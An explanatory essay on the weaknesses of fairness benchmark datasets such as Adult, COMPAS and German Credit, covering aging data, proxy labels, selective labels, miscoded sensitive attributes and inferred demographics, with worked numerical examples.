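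Whether the gap grew or shrank also depended on the measure. In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew while the calibration gap shrank, because calibration worsened mainly for men. Updating the models did not reliably help. It brought the accuracy gap almost back to its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and had no effect on it for pneumonia. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for testing many trends, but a gap that widens for all three outcomes is unlikely to be due to chance.

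*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in education, using 12 years of student records from 23 US community colleges. Adding older records to the training data could make predictions of student retention worse, mainly because the relationship between features and outcomes had changed. Predictions became less fair when the data for marginalised groups shifted differently from the data for their peers.

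In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) tested 11 algorithms on five datasets and found that shifts in the features could seriously undermine supposedly fair models, but that larger shifts did not reliably produce larger fairness gaps. They also cite a banking study in which three fairness algorithms no longer satisfied demographic parity one year after deployment.

In criminal justice, arrest risk can change greatly between generations. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed 1,057 people from Chicago. Models trained on those born between 1979 and 1988 overestimated the chance of arrest for those born in the mid-1990s by up to 89%. The overestimate appeared in every racial group, so comparing groups could miss much of it, and a benchmark can show a stable fairness gap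 even when its risk estimates are badly wrong for every group.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tracked Brazilian credit data from August 2019 to May 2020 and found a larger shift in repayment outcomes once the COVID-19 pandemic began. This may be because banks offered relief to borrowers, in which case the repayment label no longer measured quite the same thing as before.

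Newer data do not always change the fairness results. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) built models of retention in opioid treatment on data from 2015 to 2019, then repeated the procedure on data from 2020 to 2023. The equalized odds differences followed similar patterns in the newer data and were slightly smaller. Because the study built new models for each period, it does not test whether an old model stays fair. The results do suggest that a researcher with the older dataset would have reached much the same conclusions, even though the newer data cover the pandemic.

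### Recent data and data that span time

A recent dataset describes current conditions, and one that spans several years lets researchers train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones. A single survey, even a recent one, does not allow that test. Adult comes from a single old survey, so it has neither advantage.

Covering several years is not enough if researchers split the rows at random, because every year then appears in both the training set and the test set, and the model has already seen examples from the period on which it is tested. Training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones is closer to how institutions use models. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that shifts can also occur within the training set or the test set, not only between them.

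A model may be used long after it was trained. Sampson, a co-author of the Chicago study, writes in Vital City that New York City used pretrial risk assessment tools that had not changed for nearly two decades. Researchers could use a benchmark with twenty years of consistent records to measure how leaving a tool unchanged for that long affects its fairness. Old records are useful for this if the dataset also includes newer ones.

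### Waiting for the outcome

Some data cannot be recent because the outcome takes years to observe. The two-year label in COMPAS, for example, required following defendants until 2016. The table shows the newest cases a dataset could include if its records ended in December 2026.

| Outcome | Follow-up needed | Newest usable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission after surgery | 30 days | Operations in November 2026 |
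| Staying in opioid treatment | 180 days | Treatment begun in June 2026 |
| Rearrest, as in COMPAS | 2 years | Defendants scored in December 2024 |
| Any arrest from age 17 to 24 | 8 years | People who turned 17 in December 2018 |

Cleaning and releasing the data adds further delay.

Including newer cases before their follow-up is complete can create a false gap between groups. Suppose 40% of people in both groups are rearrested within two years, half of them in the first year. If everyone in group A has two years of follow-up but half of group B has only one, the recorded rates are 40% and 30%, and the dataset shows a 10-point difference in base rates that does not exist. Davis and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping operations from the last quarter of 2023.

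A shorter window, such as rearrest within six months, would give newer data but measure a different outcome. A single age limit for all benchmarks therefore makes little sense. Data from five years ago are old for hospital readmissions but recent for arrests over early adulthood, which take years to observe.

### Replacements age too

The census tasks that Ding and colleagues released in 2021 covered 2014 to 2018, so their newest original data are now eight years old. The tasks come as code that draws on an annual survey, so researchers can add later years, an advantage over a fixed file. But the $50,000 income threshold does not change with the data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses $56,000 for its version of the income task, the median at the time, but that figure will fall below the median as wages rise. Defining the threshold as each year's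 median would avoid this.

A drawback of constant updating is that results on the 2018 data are not directly comparable with results on the 2024 data. Researchers comparing a new method with an old one need to run both on the same version. Keeping dated versions would let them compare the methods on an older year and check whether the result still holds on a newer one.

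## What makes a prediction task a real one?

A dataset can cover the right people in the right year and still come with a prediction task that is no use to anyone. To spot this, it helps to ask whether someone makes a decision that the prediction would inform and, if so, whether the label records what that decision-maker needs to know.

The second test is harder to pass, because the decision-maker usually wants to predict a future outcome and the records contain only a rough proxy for it.

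| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | What the records usually contain |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a loan | Whether the applicant would repay | Whom the bank approved, or whether those people repaid |
| Releasing a defendant before trial | Whether the defendant would flee or commit a violent crime | Missed court dates and new arrests |
| Inviting an applicant to an interview | Whether the applicant would do the job well | Whom employers invited in the past |

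If the stand-in label is wrong more often for one group than for another, or wrong in a different direction, the dataset has label bias. Accuracy and error rates then compare a model's predictions with partly wrong answers. Researchers can compute the demographic parity difference without labels, but the model they test has still learned from the biased ones.

### Adult and the $50,000 threshold

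Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker gave Adult to a public data repository in 1996. According to Fabris and colleagues, it was meant to test machine learning in general on socially relevant data. Ding and colleagues date its first known use in fairness research to a 2009 paper, for which it was chosen partly because it records sensitive attributes. Nobody designed the task around a decision, and Fabris and colleagues call it "contrived". The closest real use might be a tax office that estimates incomes to find people who under-report them. But few people would want a tax office to predict a high income for them, and the office would need true incomes, while Adult has the incomes people gave in a survey.

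The documentation for Adult mentioned only a "1994 Census database", and the US Census Bureau publishes several. Ding and colleagues guessed that Adult came from the 1994 Current Population Survey. They searched the survey's more than 400 variables for ones that reproduced Adult's columns, row by row, and found exact matches for 13 of the 15. Their reconstruction includes each person's exact income, which Adult lacks, so they could change the income threshold and see what effect it had.

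The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so the original threshold left few positive cases among Black people and women. The table compares the earlier accuracy figures with the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone.

| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with incomes below $50,000 | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a standard model | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Gain over predicting a low income for everyone | 9 points | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |

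The last row is approximate because the shares are for the US population, while the accuracies are for the people in Adult. The model improves least on a blind guess for the two groups where its accuracy is highest. Ding and colleagues note that higher accuracy for these groups is unusual, since models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

They then tried thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. At each one they trained gradient boosted decision trees and applied a pre-processing, an in-processing and a post-processing intervention. Accuracy, the demographic parity difference and the true positive rate gap all varied substantially with the threshold. Achieving demographic parity or equal true positive rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The conflict between the two goals also changed, since the true positive rate gap remaining after the in-processing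 method enforced demographic parity grew steadily as the threshold rose.

A simple calculation may explain why the loss of accuracy varies. Suppose a model predicts every income correctly, so that its demographic parity difference equals the difference in base rates. Closing the difference means making some correct predictions wrong. Accuracy falls least if all of these are in the smaller group, so the minimum loss is that group's share of the data multiplied by the difference in base rates. If women make up 40% of the data, the minimum loss depends on the threshold as follows, using invented base rates.

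| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Minimum loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the median | 60% | 30% | 12 points |
| High | 30% | 10% | 8 points |
| Very high | 3% | 1% | 0.8 points |

Real models already make mistakes, so the accuracy they lose when made fair will differ, but the choice of threshold still affects how large that loss looks. A lender has reasons for choosing a particular threshold, such as the cost of a default. Adult has no decision behind it, so there is no reason to prefer $50,000 to $25,000. The 2018 income task that Ding and colleagues built as a replacement keeps the $50,000 threshold so that researchers can switch easily, though they also supply versions with other thresholds.

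Researchers still sometimes invent a decision to go with the label. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a tool for auditing software that screens job applicants. The tool scores each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race and age group set to those of the advantaged group, and flags any decision that changes. To test it on Adult, Barach treats an income above $50,000 as the decision to advance a candidate, and counts education, weekly hours and type of employer as merit. Barach reports that reviewing 5% of the decisions would find 55% of the candidates harmed by bias.

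But the people in Adult are survey respondents, not job candidates, and whether they earned more than $50,000 depended on years of pay rises, promotions and working hours. In this file 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes, but that gap in earnings is only weak evidence of how employers choose between applicants. Barach stresses that the data are real rather than synthetic, but the records contain no real hiring decisions, so the experiment provides no evidence about hiring. It does give some evidence that the tool can detect when a model relies on sensitive attributes, because that check compares the model's outputs for original and altered inputs and needs no true label.

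*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits actual hiring. It follows candidates through seven stages at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a vendor's software to search for and shortlist people. The stages include choices by the agency's staff and by employers. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but this parity hid substantial disparities. The agency also lacked key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs. A benchmark with a single label per person could not show the separate stages, the hidden disparities or the gaps in what the agency knew.

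### COMPAS and the difference between arrests and offences

COMPAS passes the first test because courts across the United States consult risk scores when they decide on bail, pretrial release, sentences and parole. The second test is a problem because the label uses arrests as a proxy for offences.

Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods offend again. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 60% of those who reoffend there, but only 40% in the second. The recorded rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. This 10-point difference in base rates comes only from policing, but no calculation on the dataset could reveal that, because it contains no record of the offences that police missed.

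The features may be mismeasured in the same way as the label. Bao and colleagues cite a former public defender in New Orleans who said that three past arrests revealed a good deal about a white man there but little about a Black man, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. If past and future arrests both depend on patrols, past arrests will predict future ones well, and the model's accuracy will look reassuring. Some researchers have proposed using only arrests for violent crime, on the theory that police treat these more evenly. Bao and colleagues point to evidence that the chance of arrest for violent crime also varies with race. In other fields, researchers add offences that people report themselves, which improves the measurement but requires interviews.

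The label also covers the wrong events and the wrong period. US courts can detain someone before trial for only a few reasons, mainly to prevent flight or violent crime. The usual COMPAS label counts any new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, including arrests after the original case had closed. Other pretrial datasets record missed court dates, which researchers often describe as "flight risk". But people also miss court because of problems with work, transport or childcare, which correlate with race and class. A court that knew the reason could offer a text message reminder or childcare instead of detention, but a yes-or-no attendance label doesn't record it.

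The data also contain plain errors. ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the COMPAS dataset, matched records from several agencies by name and date of birth, which produced some mismatches. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a more systematic mistake. ProPublica dropped people who were not rearrested if it could not follow them for two years, but kept people who were rearrested, however late they were screened.

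Suppose 100 defendants have two full years of follow-up and 36 of them are rearrested. Another 40 enter later, and police have already rearrested 16 of them. Keeping those 16 and dropping the other 24 gives 52 rearrests among 116 people, or 45%, when the correct rate is 36%. ProPublica's error was about this large. It kept 44.3% more people with a two-year rearrest than it should have, which raised the rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

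The mistake also causes leakage, meaning the data contain information about the label that would not exist when a real prediction is made. Everyone in the file with a late screening date has a rearrest, so a model given that date can infer the rearrest from it. Leakage is easy to introduce in other datasets too. Narla had to remove the ratio of family income to the poverty line from newer census data, because it includes the income the model is supposed to predict.

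*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* suggests that the error may have limited practical importance, which seems right for some measures. The extra people all have positive labels, so they don't affect a fixed score's false positive rate, and they change its true positive rate only if the score works differently on them. They do change the base rate and the share of people predicted to be rearrested who actually are. Researchers who study those quantities need the corrected data.

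### Should researchers stop using COMPAS?

Even with a perfect label, a score would not determine what happens to a defendant. Bao and colleagues note that judges depart from the scores and that local authorities decide what each score should lead to. Across tools, the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranges from 10% to 42%. In Kentucky, some low scores have led to automatic release. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores, a use the tool's guidelines prohibit. Two places could therefore use equally fair scores and detain very different people, so a smaller fairness gap on COMPAS is weak evidence that a method would make a court fairer.

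Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use criminal justice data as a generic example for testing new methods, or draw broad conclusions about courts from such data alone. They also describe experiments that ignore the setting entirely, for instance by treating a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, only because the dataset codes it as positive. Being granted bail is also not clearly a good outcome, because many defendants cannot afford to pay it.

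They advise people who do want to work on courts to collaborate with criminal justice researchers and to explain how a model would be used and what could go wrong. They also ask for better documentation of the datasets and for tests of whether a method still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong. They would prefer a well-designed simulation to COMPAS when an author includes COMPAS only because reviewers expect real data.

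One reason to keep COMPAS is that the decision it concerns is important. Fabris and colleagues classify its task as realistic and the dataset as highly relevant to society, and credit it with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. The debate over COMPAS probably would not have lasted so long if the decision were trivial. Like other real benchmark data, COMPAS was not invented to suit a method, and it allows comparison with older results, which is why *Beyond Incompatibility* uses it.

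These are good reasons to study pretrial decisions, but they do not make rearrest a better measure of offending. COMPAS seems hard to defend as a generic benchmark, because even the ranking of methods may depend on errors in the label. It is much more useful for research on those errors. A researcher could assume different rates of undetected offending for each group and report how far the results change. The criticism by Bao and colleagues does not rule out such work, since it is aimed at papers that promote a method and treat the data as a backdrop.

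### Selective labels

Even when a dataset's labels are accurate, many of the people a model would assess may have no label. A lender, for example, finds out whether someone repays only after granting a loan. A dataset has selective labels when outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. The lender is stricter with women.

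| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 54 | 36 |
| Base rate among all applicants | 60% | 60% |
| Base rate in the dataset | 68% | 90% |
| Lender's true positive rate among all applicants | 90% | 60% |
| Lender's true positive rate in the dataset | 100% | 100% |

The dataset contains only the 120 approved loans. Anyone who used it to check the lender's own policy would find a true positive rate gap of zero, because the lender approved everyone in the file. The real gap is 30 points, but the 24 women who would have repaid and received no loan are not in the data.

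The distortion can also go in the other direction. A model trained on these loans might learn that women are much safer borrowers than men, even though male and female applicants are equally likely to repay. A researcher who doesn't know how the lender chose borrowers cannot tell which way the data are distorted.

German Credit has this structure, since it covers only people to whom the bank granted loans. Its creators also oversampled bad loans, so its base rate does not match even that of the bank's approved borrowers. COMPAS has a similar problem because a person in jail cannot be arrested on the street. Fabris and colleagues note that the data do not clearly show who was detained before trial and who was released.

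A lender could get repayment labels for applicants it would normally reject by approving a small random share of them, though it would have to accept some extra defaults. A cheaper alternative is to use the bank's past decisions as the label, since every applicant received one, but this replaces missing labels with biased ones. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) gives the example of a bank that refuses a woman a loan. One model agrees with the bank, and another would have approved her. The first model is more accurate by the bank's label, but the second was right if she would have repaid, which can't be determined from a dataset that contains only the bank's decision.

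### Datasets with a biased and a fairer label

If a dataset has two labels for each person, one from a biased judgement and one closer to the truth, researchers can train a model on the biased label, as an institution might have to, and test it on the other. Earlier studies usually simulated the bias, for example by changing the labels of randomly chosen members of one group. Lenders objects that real prejudice also depends on a person's other characteristics.

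For *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders collected biased judgements from people. They started with an existing dataset of high school students that records demographic details, free time, study habits and exam grades. The fairer label is whether a student passed the final exam of a course. For the biased label, they asked participants to guess students' grades from limited information about them. They expected participants to rely on stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature, and the guesses were biased against boys.

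Lenders gives three reasons for trusting the exam results. Every student sat the exam, so there are no selective labels. Teachers usually mark with a set scheme. The pass rate was 84.34% for girls, only about 3.5 points higher than for boys. The last reason is the weakest, because similar pass rates do not prove the marking was fair. Lenders also accepts that the results may reflect unequal opportunities, such as whether a family could pay for a tutor.

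The two labels led to different conclusions about fairness interventions. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) found that interventions that do well in the usual tests do not necessarily do well on the exam results. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the same data in a larger comparison of ten methods. They trained models on the guesses, tested them on both labels and averaged the results over five random splits.

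Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate on the exam results. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the exam results, so a researcher who had only the biased guesses could have recommended the wrong method.

For example, in an invented class of 100 girls and 100 boys, 80 of each pass the exam. The guessers predict every girl's result correctly but predict that only 60 boys will pass, and all 60 do. An intervention then raises the number of boys predicted to pass to 80.

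| | Accuracy on the guesses | Accuracy on the exam results |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the guesses | 100% | 90% |
| Intervention adds the 20 boys who actually passed | 90% | 100% |
| Intervention adds 20 of the remaining 40 boys at random | 90% | 90% |

Both versions of the intervention achieve demographic parity and have 90% accuracy on the guesses, but only the exam results show that one of them chose the right boys.

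The example also relies on equal pass rates. If boys had really passed much less often than girls, forcing equal predictions would have reduced accuracy on the exam results too. In the student data the rates differ by only about 3.5 points, so the result from Defrance and colleagues may not hold in lending or other settings where actual base rates differ a lot.

The dataset is also small, with 856 records in the version Defrance and colleagues used. If a researcher held out 30% for testing, about 210 of the test students would have passed. If half of those were boys and half were girls, and true positive rates were near 0.8, the 95% interval for the gap between the two rates would be about ±11 percentage points. Five random splits of the same students help only a little. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with two labels are rare and often small, and use large census datasets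 for the rest of their comparison.

The student data do better on the second test than on the first. A school might well predict who is likely to fail so that it can offer help, but it would have past grades and teachers who know the students. The guesses came from participants in an experiment who had little information, and real teachers might be biased in a different way.

### Hiring data from an experiment

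Audit studies are another way to measure label bias, using real employers' decisions. Researchers send out fictitious job applications that are comparable except for one characteristic, such as age, and record who gets a callback. Because the applicants are equally qualified by design, a difference in callback rates is evidence of discrimination. Ordinary hiring records are weaker evidence because younger and older applicants may differ in their qualifications.

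*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier audit study that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. Applicants aged around 30 received callbacks 19% of the time, compared with 14% for those aged around 50 or 65.

They trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might to automate its screening. One common intervention equalizes the callback rates of the two age groups by deleting training records of older applicants who got no callback. They wanted to know whether this removes the discrimination or only appears to.

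To find out, Sariola and colleagues made a second set of labels. They used a model to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback would change with age. They then withdrew callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until both groups had the same callback rate, choosing the labels that age seemed most likely to have affected. They call this repairing the labels.

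The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older applicants. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A positive number means that, among applicants who should not have received a callback, the model more often predicts one for younger applicants than for older ones.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
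| Equal callback rates by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

On the original labels, the intervention seems to have overcorrected slightly, so that the models now favour older applicants, but on the repaired labels the same models still favour younger ones. The paper's headline figure of about 10% comes from the neural network, which had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels. The other model, a random forest, had a gap less than half as large.

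The contrast grew when they made the data more like ordinary hiring records. They removed résumés until 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill employers preferred. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels but younger applicants by 27 points on the repaired ones.

How reliable these numbers are depends on the repair. The audit study's design determines how many labels to change, but which ones to change is an estimate. The paper illustrates its argument with 100 younger and 100 older applicants who received no callback, and a model that wrongly selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 percentage points. The repair then moves 20 younger applicants into the no-callback group and 20 older applicants out of it. If the model selected 15 of each 20, the gap rises to 31 points. If it selected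 6 of the younger and 4 of the older applicants, in line with its existing error rates, the gap stays at 10. The hidden disparity is large only if the repair mostly changes the labels of people the model would select.

The paper's reasoning implies that callbacks should go to the older applicants whose age hurt them most, but the printed algorithm picks those with the smallest estimated effect of age, which may be a misprint. The models are also weak predictors. They scored only about 0.58 and 0.59 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, perhaps because the résumés were designed to be so similar.

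The finding that an intervention can look fair on biased labels and unfair on better ones fits the results from the student data. The size of the gap is much less certain. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of the applicants' true quality, and an audit study cannot supply one because its applicants are fictitious.

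## Which sensitive attributes must be recorded, and why are they often missing?

In an audit study the researchers invent the applicants, so they always know each one's age. Records of real people are less dependable, and a column that seems to hold a sensitive attribute may not actually record it. The best-known case is German Credit, where one column combines sex with marital status. One of its codes covers single men as well as married, divorced or separated women, so nobody can recover the sex of anyone with that code.

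For years, the dataset's documentation assigned that code to women only. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping used older German-language sources to correct the coding. The corrected version is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), and its description says the old one had "severe errors in the coding information".

| Code | People | Old documentation | Corrected documentation |
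|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Single men, and women who are not single |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |

Researchers who extract sex from the old codes get 310 women and 690 men. But 92 of the people counted as men are single women, and an unknown number of those counted as women are single men. Leaving out everyone with code 2 leaves 92 women and 598 men, but all of the women are single and all of the men are or have been married, so any gap between them could be due to marital status rather than sex.

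Many papers use the attribute anyway. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) cite eight of them in *Tackling Documentation Debt*, the conference version of their survey, and note that the practice continued for years after the correction. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found that 10 of 22 papers using German Credit reported extracting sex or gender from it. The old code table is still in circulation, for example in documentation from the software company SAS.

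The foreign-worker column has a milder error. The old documentation reversed its two codes, which implied that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany were German. A researcher who relied on it would get the size of the gap between the groups right but name the wrong group as disadvantaged. Swapping the labels corrects this error, but relabelling can't separate the men and women whom the sex code mixes together.

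German Credit records age in years, so researchers who need this dataset can at least group people by age. Foreign-worker status is less useful, even with the correct codes, because fewer than 50 of the 1,000 borrowers are foreign workers, which leaves fewer than 15 in a typical test set.

### What the documentation needs to explain

A dataset must include sensitive attributes and document them. Fabris and colleagues call the field's shortage of documentation a debt and divide it into opacity, where nobody has properly described a dataset, and sparsity, where a good description exists but does not reach the people who use the data. German Credit had a problem with opacity until 2019 and has had one with sparsity since.

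Several formats exist for describing datasets. A datasheet contains answers to more than fifty questions, including why someone created the dataset, how they collected it and who maintains it. A dataset nutrition label gives statistics, including how the variables are distributed. Fabris and colleagues wrote both for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but could not do the same for every dataset in their survey. They wrote shorter "data briefs" for more than 200 datasets, covering the purpose, features, sensitive attributes and how the labels were made. They queried the datasets' creators and other experts, and 79 people replied.

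The most useful details about a sensitive attribute are probably who recorded it, what each code means, which answers people could choose from, and what happened to missing values. The German Credit error would have been easier to catch if the old documentation had linked to the original German code table.

Papers also need to document what they did with the attribute. Simson and colleagues could not reconstruct which sensitive attributes researchers had used in 23 of the 262 prediction experiments they checked. They argue that explicit mistakes are better than hidden ones, because a reader who sees that a paper extracted sex from German Credit knows to distrust the result.

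### Which attributes are missing?

The same study provides the most systematic evidence on which attributes fairness datasets contain. Simson and colleagues examined 36 tabular datasets and how 142 papers used them. Many papers used several datasets, so they treated each of the 280 paper-dataset combinations as an experiment.

The list of attributes that a dataset ought to include comes from anti-discrimination law. Its sources are six human rights documents, from the United Nations, Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia, the Americas and the European Union, as well as US law on lending and EU law on hiring. The table shows how many of these eight sources name each attribute.

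| Attribute | Legal sources that name it | Fairness datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Religion or belief | 8 | In none of the 36 |
| Disability | 5 | Disability or health in 3, never used as a sensitive attribute |
| Property or economic status | 5 | Socioeconomic attributes are more common, but researchers often ignore them |
| Political opinion | 4 | In none of the 36 |

All eight sources also name race and either sex or gender, the attributes that fairness researchers study most. Only four name age. The law therefore doesn't fully explain which attributes the datasets include. If it did, religion would be as common in them as race.

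Data protection law partly explains why sensitive attributes are missing, but Simson and colleagues argue that it is not the whole explanation. Wealth is the clearest example, because many datasets describe people's finances, but researchers usually treat wealth as the thing to predict, as in Adult, or as an ordinary feature, as in credit scoring. They suggest that people tend to see wealth as earned, which makes unequal treatment of the poor look less like discrimination. Lenders also have to consider whether someone can afford a loan. This is a good reason not to equalize approval rates between rich and poor, but it doesn't justify leaving their error rates unmeasured.

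Disability is hard to record well. A yes-or-no column would put a blind applicant and one with chronic pain in the same group, although a model might treat them very differently. Splitting the column by condition would produce many small groups. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act also restricts what employers may ask about it. Some critics think statistical fairness measures oversimplify disability so much that researchers should look beyond them. Simson and colleagues accept part of this criticism but still think the measures could help detect bias.

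A dataset that records race still needs a religion column, even though the two attributes overlap. US statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so a dataset that records only race could entirely hide discrimination against many Muslims. A person may also face racial and religious discrimination at once.

A sensible minimum is to record the attributes that the relevant law protects and on which discrimination is plausible in the decision at hand, rather than every sensitive attribute. For hiring in the EU, that would mean sex, ethnic origin, age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, which is far more than any hiring dataset is likely to offer. For US lending, the minimum would also include marital status and receipt of public assistance. Recording several attributes for the same people helps, because researchers can't measure how a model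 treats Black women using one dataset that records only sex and another that records only race.

### Dropping and merging small groups

Even when a dataset records an attribute in detail, researchers often discard the detail. Simson and colleagues looked at how papers handle race in COMPAS, which records six racial categories.

| Category in the file | People |
|---|---|
| African-American | 3,696 |
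| Caucasian | 2,454 |
| Hispanic | 637 |
| Other | 377 |
| Asian | 32 |
| Native American | 18 |

Of 69 papers that used COMPAS, 59 included enough information to reconstruct how they handled race. Only one kept all six racial categories, while 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged them. Of the 59, 53 ended up with just two groups, most often by keeping only Black and white defendants. Keeping only those defendants removes 1,064 of the 7,214 people in the dataset, about 15%. Only the paper that kept all six categories retained Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

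This is statistically defensible for a group of 18 people, which is too small for a useful estimate of the error rate, but not for the 637 Hispanic defendants, who are numerous enough for at least a rough one. Simson and colleagues suspect that convenience is a large part of the reason. Many fairness interventions work only with two groups, and methods are easier to compare when there are only two.

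Merging groups keeps everyone in the data but changes what the gap measures. Suppose a model wrongly labels 40% of Black defendants as future reoffenders, 20% of white defendants and 40% of everyone else. If a researcher compares Black defendants with all others, about 70% of the comparison group is white, and its combined rate is 26%. The measured gap is 14 points, although the gap between Black and white defendants is 20. It also hides that the model wrongly labels defendants from other minorities as often as Black defendants.

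It would be better to keep the small groups in the training data and the overall results. For Native Americans in COMPAS, a researcher could report only that the sample is too small to tell whether a fairness intervention works for them. That is still useful, because it discourages readers from assuming that it does.

### How does anyone know a person's race or sex?

Someone has to decide which group a person belongs to, and there are three common ways to do so.

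People may report a sensitive attribute themselves, as in a census. This is usually the best source for how they identify, although some will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. Someone else may instead record the attribute by looking, as police officers often do. Observers make mistakes, but their impressions can be more relevant if the concern is how officials treat people, because an official who discriminates acts on what he or she perceives.

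The third way is to infer the attribute from other information, such as a name, an address or behaviour. FairJob, a dataset of job advertisements, has no recorded gender, so its gender column holds an inferred proxy.

US regulators have often inferred race from surnames and addresses. Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood has 0.03% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for Black and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for white, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 0.018 / 0.022, or 82%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. An auditor can then put each applicant in the most likely group or use the probabilities as weights.

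### What a proxy does to a measured gap

When a proxy stands in for a missing sensitive attribute, its errors usually make the gap between groups look smaller, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Suppose a lender approves 70% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 women, and a proxy based on first names gets the sex right for 80% of each. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are 66% and 54%, so a 20-point gap appears as 12 points.

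| | Labelled as men | Labelled as women |
|---|---|---|
| Actual men | 800 | 200 |
| Actual women | 200 | 800 |
| Approved | 560 + 100 = 660 | 140 + 400 = 540 |
| Approval rate | 66% | 54% |

The measured gap is 12 points, while the true gap is 20. If p is the share of people labelled as men who really are men, and q is the share of people labelled as women who really are women, then

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap.

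Here p and q are both 0.8, so the measured gap is 0.6 times the true one. The formula also works for the true positive rate gap if p and q are calculated among people with a positive label.

The problem is worse for small groups. Suppose 10% of 2,000 applicants belong to a minority and the proxy is right for 90% of each group. It correctly labels 180 of the 200 minority applicants, but it also mislabels 180 of the 1,800 others. Only half of the 360 people it labels as minority applicants actually are. A true gap of 20 points between the groups would be measured as about 10, although the proxy is more accurate than the one in the previous example.

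If researchers know p and q, they can divide the measured gap by (p + q − 1) to recover the true gap. To estimate p and q, they need at least a sample of people whose real group they know. The correction also magnifies the sampling error, and in the minority example it would turn an interval of ±5 points into about ±10.

The usual way of extracting sex from German Credit produces a proxy with an unknown error rate. Of the 690 people labelled as men, 598 (87%) are men. But the share of women among people with code 2, who are all labelled as women, could be almost anything. If it is half, the measured gap between the sexes is about 0.37 times the true gap. If it is below 13%, the gap changes sign, and the wrong sex appears to have the advantage.

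All of this assumes that, within each true group, the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome, which is often false. Suppose half of 1,000 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the lender approves 40% of them, and half live elsewhere, where it approves 60%. All 1,000 white applicants live elsewhere, and the lender approves 70% of them. The true gap is 20 points. A proxy based only on neighbourhood would label the first half of the Black applicants correctly and the other half as white. The measured rates would be 40% and 67%, a gap of 27 points. So a researcher with a proxy cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

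Errors in a proxy for a sensitive attribute carry over to fairness interventions that use the proxy. For example, a lender that infers gender from first names and sets different thresholds for men and women would apply the wrong threshold to everyone whose gender it infers incorrectly.

### European law on sensitive data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not included, although the ordinary data protection rules still apply to them. Because the article covers data that reveal ethnic origin, inferring ethnicity from a surname probably does not avoid the ban.

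The exceptions include explicit consent and, where there is a basis in law, scientific research and reasons of substantial public interest. Until recently it was unclear whether a company that wanted to check its own model for racial bias could rely on any of these. Article 10(5) of the 2024 EU AI Act clarified this for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, by allowing them to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

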